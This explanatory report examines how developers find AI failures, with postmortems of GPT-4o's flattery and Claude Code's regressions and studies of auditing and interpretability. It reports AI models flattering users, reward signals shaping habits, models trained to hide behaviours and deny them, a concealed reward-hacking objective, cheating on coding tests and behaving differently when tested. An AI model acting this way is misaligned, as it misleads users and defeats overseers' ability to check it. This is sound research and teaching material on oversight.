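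Users can also give a more reliable assistant lower ratings. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini different instructions and tested how well it kept to correct answers when a user repeatedly disagreed. When told to put accuracy before agreement, it ended with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% when it had no special instructions. In a study of 200 people discussing political questions, the version told to prioritize accuracy received lower average ratings for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41 out of 5) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). Another 198 people used the assistants to improve their emails, and the quality of the final drafts did not differ detectably.

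Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The instructions may also have changed the assistant's tone, so participants may have disliked how it disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Participants did not rate versions told to be more sycophantic significantly higher than the ordinary version, which already agreed with users often.

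Ratings from real use show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues used a model to find conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude. These conversations received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for example after sending a message Claude had written and deciding that "it wasn't me". Users can click thumbs-down when they recognise a harm, but someone who has come to believe something false has no reason to do so.

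The study shows that a high approval rate is no evidence that these conversations are harmless. It can't establish that users liked them because of the harmful element, since nobody knows how those users would have rated a more cautious reply.

Training models on user approval may reinforce the problem. OpenAI trained the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The outcome depends on what else goes into the training. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to score replies for being helpful, honest and harmless. Selecting the replies it scored highest did not substantially change the share that encouraged this kind of dependence or false belief.

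### Users who look for failures on purpose

With ordinary feedback, developers wait for someone to encounter a problem and report it. In a user audit, developers or outside researchers ask people, especially those the system might treat badly, to look for problems. User audits are one option for the teams that wanted advice from affected groups when planning their breakdowns but had no way to get it.

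*WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for auditing programs that generate images. Users compare images from different requests, reflect on what might be harmful, and write a structured report that other users can discuss and verify. In an early trial, one participant asked for "An African man and his car" and suspected a bias in the objects the program associated with particular people. The participant then added "in the U.S." and "in Africa" to the request to see what changed. This small experiment gives a developer more useful information than a complaint about one picture would.

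Participants often found harmful images by drawing on places, jobs and hobbies they knew well, although most did so only after the researchers suggested it. Deng and colleagues also cite a study in which people with disabilities reviewed generated images and noticed that the images mostly showed disabled people in wheelchairs and as sad, lonely and incapable. A developer without experience of disability might see nothing wrong with any single picture.

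Twitter offered a bounty in 2021 to people who found biases in its image-cropping program, and OpenAI ran a contest for feedback on problematic ChatGPT replies. All seven practitioners in Deng and colleagues' initial interviews used crowdsourcing platforms to recruit outside testers. *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026), which reports on designing audit tools with teachers in Hawaiʻi, warns that these platforms may not produce the best results. Recruitment can also leave out whole groups of users. *Investigating Youth AI Auditing* (2025) notes that research on user audits has often neglected young people.

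There is less evidence about what companies do with the findings. After 45 people had spent three weeks auditing the image generator Stable Diffusion, Deng and colleagues showed the results to ten industry practitioners. The practitioners thought the reports were useful enough to act on and could imagine using the auditing system in their own work. This is encouraging evidence of their intentions, but it doesn't show that they fixed any faults.

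Developers receive many separate reports and have difficulty deciding which matter. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a tool that combines individual audits for developers. It also describes IndieLabel, an earlier system in which a person labels a small set of outputs and software estimates how that person would judge the rest, partly from other people's labels.

Even a well-organised audit can't show how often a failure occurs in normal use, because the participants are trying to cause failures. Once they find one, a developer can measure how common it is in real conversations and add the auditors' examples to the tests for the next version.

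## How developers traced three failures that their tests missed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both described failures that their tests missed and users later noticed. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Anthropic's Claude models gave some users worse answers in August and September 2025, and its programming agent, Claude Code, got worse in March and April 2026. Both of Anthropic's problems lasted six weeks or more, largely because several faults overlapped.

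### How the flattering GPT-4o passed its tests

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that each major update combines many small training changes that engineers first test separately. The April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, included changes to memory, fresher data and a new use of customer feedback.

In this stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. OpenAI added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

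Before the release, the company had three kinds of evidence:

- Its offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, the small number of people who tried the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for the New York Times, add that these people were also more likely to return each day.
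- In informal vibe checks, some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

The A/B tests were unlikely to reveal the problem because they measured thumbs ratings, preferences between replies and usage, all of which can rise if people enjoy flattery. OpenAI also used thumbs ratings both to train and to test the model, so the test wasn't an independent check on the training.

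Accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI's managers overruled a specific objection rather than a vague feeling, which is harder to excuse.

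The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained right away. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and the model replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and didn't require knowing the cause.

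### What OpenAI knows about the cause

OpenAI knows which changes went into the update and that its release process had no sycophancy test. It is less certain how those changes produced the flattery. Its "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed. It believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs ratings probably made the problem worse. It has seen memory increase sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that this happens broadly.

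OpenAI could settle the question by retraining the model without the thumbs signal, then without the memory change, and so on, and measuring sycophancy each time. It has not published such an experiment.

Other accounts are more definite. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's teams found that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe the restored version, from late March, as sycophantic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. A reward signal added in April can't explain flattery in a March version, though it could have made an existing tendency worse.

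An outsider suggested another cause, the system prompt. Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the withdrawn version's prompt, which included the instruction to "match the user's vibe". He compared it with the prompt in use after the rollback and found that the wording had changed. But OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on Sunday night as an emergency measure, so the two would differ whether or not the old wording had caused the flattery. Running the withdrawn model with each prompt would show how much the wording mattered.

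*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", so the word was nearly 80 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI's researchers then compared training replies to the same tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward signal for the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with creatures higher.

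During training, goblins also became more common in replies without the Nerdy setting, by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the habit had spread from that setting to others. OpenAI removed the reward signal, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins even more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI had not yet reported results from a model trained without the signal. Even so, the company has offered much better evidence about the goblins than about the flattery, because the researchers found where the habit was concentrated and then found a reward that favoured it.

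### Did OpenAI make the changes it promised?

OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy before releases. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

OpenAI reports these falls in relative terms and doesn't give the rates themselves. It also used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so if the same grader produced the test results, Goodhart's law may explain some of the improvement.

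OpenAI also tested for flattery when it made a small change in August 2025 to give GPT-5 a warmer tone. It reported that internal tests showed no increase, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*. In May 2025, OpenAI was researching emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but its release process did not cover it. By October, OpenAI had added tests for emotional reliance to its published safety results, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes emotional reliance among the tests for users under 18.

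OpenAI only partly kept its promise to communicate better. It now announces even small adjustments in its *Model Release Notes*, such as a March 2026 change that made GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer teasers like "You'll never believe…". It had also promised to explain the known limitations of such updates, which it did for a voice update in June 2025 but not for any of its 2026 changes to tone.

OpenAI's most important promise was to block a release for bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. Outsiders can't easily check whether it does, because unreleased versions leave no public trace.

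### Three bugs at once in Claude

Anthropic's first problem came from the machinery that runs the models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults from August 2025:

| Fault | Began | What happened | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | August 5 | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | September 4–16, but later on Amazon's cloud |
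| Corrupted output | August 25 | A wrong setting made unlikely tokens probable, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in English replies | September 2 |
| Token selection | August 25–26 | New code triggered a hidden fault that could drop the most probable next token | September 4 for Haiku 3.5, September 12 for Opus 3 |

Users began to complain in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, after the complaints became more frequent and persistent.

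At first, the routing fault affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change to how engineers spread traffic across servers unintentionally sent more requests to the wrong ones. Complaints jumped that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them to the change. In the worst hour, on August 31, the fault affected 16% of requests.

The routing was "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests from the same user were likely to go there too. The overall share of misrouted requests therefore understates what some users experienced. Suppose each user sends 50 requests and 0.8% of all requests go to the wrong server. If each request were routed independently, about a third of users would get at least one reply from the wrong server, and usually just one. If users always stayed on their first server, only 0.8% of them would be affected,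 but all 50 of their replies would come from the wrong server.

Actual routing was between these extremes. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and some had many. Their complaints therefore contradicted reports from people who saw nothing wrong, although both groups described their own experience accurately.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety tests and released its changes to small groups first. It acknowledges that its evaluations were too noisy and missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Claude was less likely to recover when a user was stuck on the wrong server. The company also decided to run quality tests continuously on its live systems, because a test that bypasses live routing can't detect a routing fault.

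Privacy rules slowed the search too. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, particularly ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples they needed to reproduce a fault. A thumbs-down or bug report was useful partly because it gave them a conversation to examine.

### A workaround that hid another bug

The token-selection fault was the hardest of the three to trace. Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks at random among the more likely ones. Anthropic runs some of its models on Google's TPU chips. It splits each of these models across many chips, which must all identify the same tokens as most likely.

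In December 2024, Anthropic found that the most likely token sometimes disappeared and added a workaround. The token disappeared because some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so the steps could rank different tokens highest. In August 2025, engineers fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer necessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a separate fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. This method returned completely wrong results for certain numbers of simultaneous requests and model configurations.

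The fault appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers eventually reproduced it in a short piece of code that gave the right answer on ordinary processors, so they traced the fault to the software for TPUs. They switched to an exact method and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and had user reports consistent with it for Opus 3. It could not reproduce the fault in Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution.

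### Claude Code in 2026

Six months later, users complained that Claude Code had become forgetful and less intelligent. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes to the product. The changes did not affect developers who used the models directly through the API.

The first change, on March 4, lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. On high, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In internal tests, Claude was slightly less intelligent on medium but responded much faster on most tasks. Anthropic thought this was a good tradeoff, but it underestimated how much users would mind the loss of quality.

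Anthropic then made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. This didn't necessarily mean they were satisfied, though a team could easily read it that way. On Hacker News, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team called the new default "a sweet spot" for most users. One person replied that they had not known about the change until the quality "nosedived", and that they had lost perhaps a day of work. Anthropic restored the old default on April 7.

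The second change, on March 26, contained a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can use it in later steps. Engineers wanted to delete the old reasoning once when a session resumed after more than an hour's break, to make resuming cheaper. The bug caused the software to delete it at every turn for the rest of the session. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools.

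The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only after a long break, and two unrelated changes made it harder to reproduce inside the company. One was an experiment that ran only on internal servers. The other changed how the program displayed Claude's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on April 10.

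Engineers later gave the faulty code to Claude models to review. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

### Removing one line at a time

The third change, made on April 16, added an instruction to Claude Code's system prompt to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic had tested the prompt for several weeks and found no decline.

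During the investigation, Anthropic's engineers performed an ablation, in which they removed individual lines from the prompt and measured the effect of each on a broader set of tests. On one test, the length limit lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

A drop this small can easily be chance, although chance is less likely because both models showed it. Anthropic doesn't report how many tests it ran or how many tasks each contained. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) describe a more sensitive check in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They developed it at Amazon for changes meant to make models run faster, but it also suits prompt changes. The method is to give both versions the same tasks and look only at those that one passed and the other failed.

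Suppose a team tries 1,000 tasks with and without the length limit:

| | Passes with the limit | Fails with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passes without the limit | 435 | 65 |
| Fails without the limit | 35 | 465 |

The success rate is 50% without the limit and 47% with it. If the limit made no difference, the 100 tasks with different results should split roughly evenly, and a split of 65 to 35 or worse against the limit would occur only about 0.2% of the time. A team that compared 50% with 47% as if they came from separate sets of tasks would calculate a probability of about 9% instead, and might well dismiss the drop as noise.

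With enough tasks, Kübler and colleagues could detect drops as small as 0.3%. They recommend leaving out tasks whose result is unlikely to change, because those tasks cost money to run and add no information about whether a model has got worse.

Removing one line at a time can miss a fault if two lines both make Claude too brief. This may matter here because a Reddit user claimed that instructions to be brief remained in the prompt after April 20. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that this user got better results after writing a script to counteract them, and presents this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script targeted five bad habits at once, so the results can't show which instruction was at fault.

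### Why user reports were decisive

Anthropic says it could find and fix the problems because users sent feedback from within Claude Code or posted specific examples that others could reproduce. Unlike the company's testers, these users were running the public version of the program and had resumed sessions after leaving them for an hour.

The most useful reports came with a record of the session. When one user complained that the work was rushed even at high effort, bcherny asked for a bug report ID so the team could tell whether there was a fault or just normal variation. Another user replied with a list of IDs.

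Users were less reliable at identifying causes. Stella Laurenzo published an analysis of 6,852 of her Claude Code session files. According to InfoQ, it showed that Claude was doing less research before editing code and reasoning less deeply. bcherny replied that a new setting had hidden the model's reasoning from saved transcripts without reducing it, which probably distorted the analysis.

Anthropic's account doesn't explain everything in the analysis either. According to the analysis, much of the decline in reasoning happened before the end of February, but the earliest of Anthropic's three causes dates from March. bcherny mentioned another possible cause that isn't among those three, a February 9 change that let the model set the length of its own reasoning.

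Fortune (2026) reports that, in the meantime, some customers felt "gaslit" by the company's response and several had cancelled their subscriptions.

Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, to run a broad set of tests on every change to the system prompt, and to release more gradually any changes that might reduce intelligence. It had promised better tests on its live systems after the 2025 bugs, but its tests missed these faults too. This may be because tests of the models through the API would not include Claude Code's prompt or its handling of old sessions.

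### The groups that mattered

In all three cases, the useful comparisons were between technical conditions, not between kinds of people:

| Case | From first change to last fix | Where the failure was concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 2025 | About 5 days | Model version |
| Claude, 2025 | About 6 weeks, longer on Amazon's cloud | Model, hardware, type of server, date |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Almost 7 weeks | Program version, date, effort setting, sessions resumed after a break |

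Breaking the results down by age or gender would probably not have helped Anthropic, because a long break in a session can affect anyone and every group would have included both resumed and uninterrupted sessions. Breaking them down by length of break requires logging that length, which a team can easily forget to do.

OpenAI reacted faster partly because everyone received the same new version within two days and a single reply often revealed the flattery. Anthropic's faults started on different dates and had different symptoms, so to engineers, the complaints together looked like a random decline with no single cause.

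### A sequence for finding the cause

The three cases suggest an order of work for a team whose users complain while its tests look normal.

1. Collect reports, each with the conversation, time and software version. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how common a fault is, because of response bias, and press coverage can prompt more people to complain.
2. Find what the reports share, and check whether it is less common in ordinary traffic. OpenAI's Nerdy setting stood out because it produced so few responses and so many goblins. The team should also compare the dates of complaints with its record of changes, including routine ones. If the symptoms don't fit together, it may be dealing with several faults and should sort the reports before looking for a cause.
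3. Reproduce the failure under the user's conditions. If engineers can't, they should first look for differences between their own setup and the user's, because the fault may be real and their setup may be hiding it.
4. Change one component and keep everything else the same, using the same tasks before and after. If no single change makes a difference, try pairs.
5. Confirm the repair. The failing example should now work, and the failure should become rarer among live users in the conditions where it was concentrated. A fall in complaints is weaker evidence, since people may simply have stopped reporting. The example then becomes a permanent test.

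Neither company published before-and-after rates for live users in its reports on these three cases, so outsiders cannot check whether the fixes worked for those users.

When a fault is doing serious harm, a team should restore the old version first and investigate afterwards, as OpenAI did. It should keep a copy of the faulty version for testing. If restoring the old version removes the problem, the cause was somewhere in the update, which may have contained dozens of changes. The old version may also have a milder form of the same fault, as the earlier version of GPT-4o apparently did.

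Developers who find a failure's cause still have to decide what to do about it, as van der Maden and colleagues' interviews showed. For the effort setting, Anthropic had to decide how much quality to give up for speed.

### Which failures companies write about

Companies choose which failures to describe, and they write the accounts themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic published these three after users had complained loudly in public, so the cases don't show that users usually find faults before automated monitoring does. They also don't show how often tests miss a failure, because companies are unlikely to publish a report on a fault that nobody noticed or could trace.

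Companies may write very little about failures they catch themselves. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a new version of its o4-mini model less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. OpenAI described this in a single sentence in its release notes. In January 2026, it accidentally reduced the thinking time of GPT-5.2's "Extended" setting, a fault much like Claude Code's lower effort, and took more than three weeks to correct it. OpenAI didn't explain in the notes who noticed the fault.

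## Whether this evidence explains how a system works

Anthropic's engineers found that a length limit in Claude Code's prompt lowered its test scores, but they did not explain what happened inside the model to cause the drop. Engineers can often fix a fault once they know which part of the system causes it, but explaining how the model turns its input into a bad answer is harder.

Developers usually start with individual cases. Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *What Did My AI Learn?* (2022), describe how data scientists form beliefs about a model. Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues (2025), in *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models*, list the four stages of this process as instances and outputs, schemas, hypothesis and assessment. At the kettle shop, they might look like this:

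1. A developer reads 30 conversations in which the chatbot failed.
2. She groups them and notices that many are about kettles received as gifts.
3. She suspects that the chatbot fails because it insists on an order number, which people who were given a kettle don't have.
4. She replays the conversations with an order number added and counts how many now succeed.

Ten data scientists thought aloud while choosing an image-captioning model with a tool built around this framework, and their reasoning matched the tool's workflow. But the tool may have led them through the stages, so the study is weak evidence of how people work without it.

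Many developers never reach the last stage. Cabrera, Fu and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 practitioners for *Zeno*. Eleven invented their own inputs to look for failures, and ten wrote sets of test cases to find out how common a suspected failure was. The other eight did not write such sets, though they all wanted to test more.

### Explanations that people accept too easily

Software can also suggest explanations, for example by ranking inputs by their influence on a model's predictions. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists use two such tools on a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted or posed six problems. In one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age in the data, so the model predicted unusually high incomes at that age.

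Only four of the 11 noticed anything odd about this. One participant said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it", and decided it made sense. On average, participants identified 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared most important. This group was less confident that the model was reasonable, but considered it about as ready for use as the others did.

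Clearer explanations may not solve this problem. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people were more likely to misinterpret explanations that were easy to understand, and were overconfident when they did. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, propose a reason: people who have a plausible explanation don't look for the accurate one. They took this idea from research on organisations and did not test it on AI users.

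None of these studies tested dashboards or group breakdowns. But a manager who looks at a chart of success rates by language and sees that Polish customers fare worse may also feel that she already knows why.

### The argument that records cannot explain

Suppose people read the evidence perfectly. There is still an argument that metrics, breakdowns and feedback can't explain how a system works:

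- Different internal processes can produce the same recorded behaviour.
- The record covers only inputs that have already occurred.
- Therefore the record can't settle which process is at work, or what the system will do with new inputs.

For example, the shop's chatbot is supposed to pass any refund above 100 dollars to a human, and it has always done so. One model might do this by comparing the amount with 100. Another might pass on amounts from 101 to 999 because it has learned to look for three digits. The two models' records would be identical until a customer asked for "a hundred and twenty dollars" in words.

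### Do models with equal scores work alike?

The best-known evidence that systems can get similar results through different processes comes from *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained the same models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices during training. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary tests.

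Ten versions of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the random seed used for the last stage of training. Their performance varied more on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of photographs did not easily explain this. The risk scores of two versions were almost equally reliable on each of four familiar cameras, but their reliability clearly differed on the new one.

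They found something similar in BERT, an early language model. They made 100 versions that worked out whom a pronoun referred to. All were between 96.0% and 96.5% accurate, but some relied much more than others on gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

However, these models' records may have differed even though their scores were equal. D'Amour and colleagues also trained an image classifier 50 times. All the versions were about 76% accurate, but any two versions gave different answers for an average of 16% of the test images. Someone who compared the answers image by image could have told them apart. Panavas and colleagues describe three models that detect cars with the same average precision, although one mostly finds the fronts of cars and the others mostly find the backs.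 A breakdown by viewing angle would reveal this difference. Much of the evidence on underspecification therefore shows the weakness of overall metrics more clearly than the weakness of a complete record.

More recent work looks inside language models. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied versions of Pythia-14M, a very small language model, trained with different random seeds. The versions learned to distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words at a very similar pace. But the attention heads (parts of the model that bring in information from other words) that mattered most for this were in different layers in different versions. This supports the argument only in part, because the same process could occur in different layers.

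Other results suggest that training is fairly consistent. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and found that they developed very consistently, apart from some outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. These probabilities diverged sharply at one point in training. They later became more alike again in larger models, but not in the smallest.

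Two different processes can leave the same record, just as two programs can compute the same function in different ways. These studies don't establish how often this happens in today's large models. Larger models may give more similar answers, but that wouldn't show that they produce those answers by the same process.

### Inputs nobody has tried

New inputs usually resemble old ones, so it matters less that a log contains only past inputs. The retinal models became unpredictable when the camera changed, but a hospital would know about that change.

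The danger is greatest when nobody knows which change matters. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours. Some gave only positive feedback to people who said they were researchers at Anthropic, and treated everyone else normally. If no such user had talked to one of these models, its logs could contain millions of conversations without showing the favouritism, and a breakdown by user group would not include the favoured group.

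### Finding causes without opening the model

Developers can write their own inputs instead of waiting for new ones to arrive. They can find causes by changing one detail of a request, as OpenAI did with users' names, or one component of the system, as in an ablation. Neither method requires access to the model's internals.

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) tested the limits of this approach. They trained eight models to predict outcomes for stroke patients, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. Some copies underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had an implausible jump in risk at a certain age, blood pressure or delay. GPT-6 Astra then audited each of the 32 models three times. It could only invent patients and see the predictions for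 them.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits. The three misses all involved the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model, and the formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' predictions on average. For two neural networks, the researchers repeated the audit with access to the networks' weights, the numbers they had learned in training. The formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation with the weights and 94.7% without them.

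This is good evidence that an auditor can learn from the outside what a model computes. But the flaws were large, and the instructions listed the three kinds of problem to look for. A simple program written to detect those problems found all 24 flaws.

GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that hardly mattered. Of the 1,089 reports the researchers could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of the failed reports described something real but very small in the model, while 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers could not find there. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models without a planted flaw. A developer would have to check each report with further queries.

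The stroke models also had only 25 inputs, such as age and blood pressure, so an auditor could vary them one by one. A chatbot accepts almost any text, and no auditor can try every detail that might matter.

Even an excellent imitation of a system may work differently from the original. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes between behavioural faithfulness, where an explanation gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatory faithfulness, where its steps also match the model's internal steps. Liu and Yang measured only behavioural faithfulness. Their formulas had a median of 128 terms, and a neural network that gives similar answers need not calculate any of those terms.

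### When a reliable prediction is enough

Many decisions don't require knowing a system's internal steps. For example, a doctor who knows that a program often misses a disease in photographs from one camera can check those photographs herself, even if she doesn't know why the program misses it.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this idea with 225 people, who had to spot fake reviews or classify satellite images or birds. Some worked alone, some had help from an AI that they were told was 90% accurate, and some had the same help and also saw a note whenever an item belonged to a group on which the AI did badly. The note gave the AI's accuracy for that group but did not explain its errors.

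The notes could make people more accurate by helping them correct the AI where it was weak and rely on it more for items without a note. The notes did not always help, because people sometimes noticed the errors anyway or did not know the right answer even after the warning.

A group breakdown can be useful without explaining how a system works, but it becomes less useful when the system or its users change. A record of a model's good behaviour also can't rule out that it will behave badly later.

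### What access to the inside adds

Mechanistic interpretability studies how a model's internal mechanisms produce its behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, explains that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Researchers hope internal evidence will reveal failures, such as deception, that behaviour alone does not.

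In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to have an objective and conceal it. The objective involved reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing what the developers intended. Four teams who had not been told the objective tried to discover it, and three succeeded. Such exercises make it hard to compare methods, because people can't search again once they know the answer.

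Sheshadri and colleagues instead used an AI investigator, which can start afresh every time. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and trained each one not to admit to it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

With an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most successful tool raised this to 58.0%, and it did not read the model's internals. It used another model to write many openings for the tested model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the internals did less well:

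- On models trained on documents that described the hidden behaviour, with the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%.
- On models trained on example conversations instead, the rate hardly changed, at 34.4% compared with 33.5%.
- On models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools made the investigator slightly worse.

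Internal evidence helped in some cases. One model was biased against the regulation of AI. When the investigator could only chat with the model, it discovered this bias in one of 16 attempts. It succeeded in eight of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to name. Some of the features concerned AI governance, so the investigator asked the model about it. But two of the tools that only generated prompts led to success in 15 of 16 attempts.

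The right clue was not always enough. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have used the clue better.

*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result, in which information from interpretability tools significantly increased an auditor's success at discovering what a model was hiding. The comparison was with an auditor that saw only a prompt and the model's response, whereas Sheshadri and colleagues' investigator could ask any question. Internal evidence may therefore add a lot to a fixed record, such as a log, but much less to a good series of questions.

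Training data can also explain where a behaviour came from. Someone with only ChatGPT's conversations could have traced its mentions of goblins to the Nerdy setting, but not to the training reward that favoured them.

### Several explanations for one network

As with records, more than one explanation can fit internal evidence. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines a tiny neural network that performs XOR, an operation that gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and otherwise 0. Although there are only four possible pairs of inputs and the researchers could inspect every part of the network, they found many different circuits, or parts of the network, that did the whole calculation perfectly. Each circuit also had several valid interpretations.

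*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that this lack of a unique explanation accounts for several known weaknesses of interpretability. Explanations that fit the existing data equally well can disagree about new data, and researchers who make different technical choices can reach different explanations.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that evidence about circuits did not hold up when the analysis varied in seven defensible ways. It also describes two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour, and a third that found both partly correct. A company that gave a regulator only one such analysis could make its knowledge of the model look much more certain than it was.

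Internal evidence is still useful despite these results. An explanation deserves more confidence if it correctly predicts what will happen in cases that nobody used to construct it, whether those involve new inputs or changes to part of the network. Explanations based on internal evidence need to meet this standard just as explanations based on behaviour do. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with the important failures that behavioural methods miss.

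### Claims about what a model is trying to do

The hardest claims to support are about a model's aims. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users. It might be seeking their approval, or it might just have a habit of writing compliments. A developer can't find out which by counting the compliments, but could tell the chatbot that a particular user dislikes praise. The chatbot should then stop if it was seeking approval, but might carry on if it only had a habit.

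How much evidence developers need depends partly on what "aim" means. If it is only shorthand for what the model tends to do, varied tests of behaviour may be enough. If it means that the model represents a goal internally and chooses its actions to reach it, developers also need evidence about the model's internal workings. They also have to consider evaluation awareness, since a model that recognises a test might behave as though it had a different aim.

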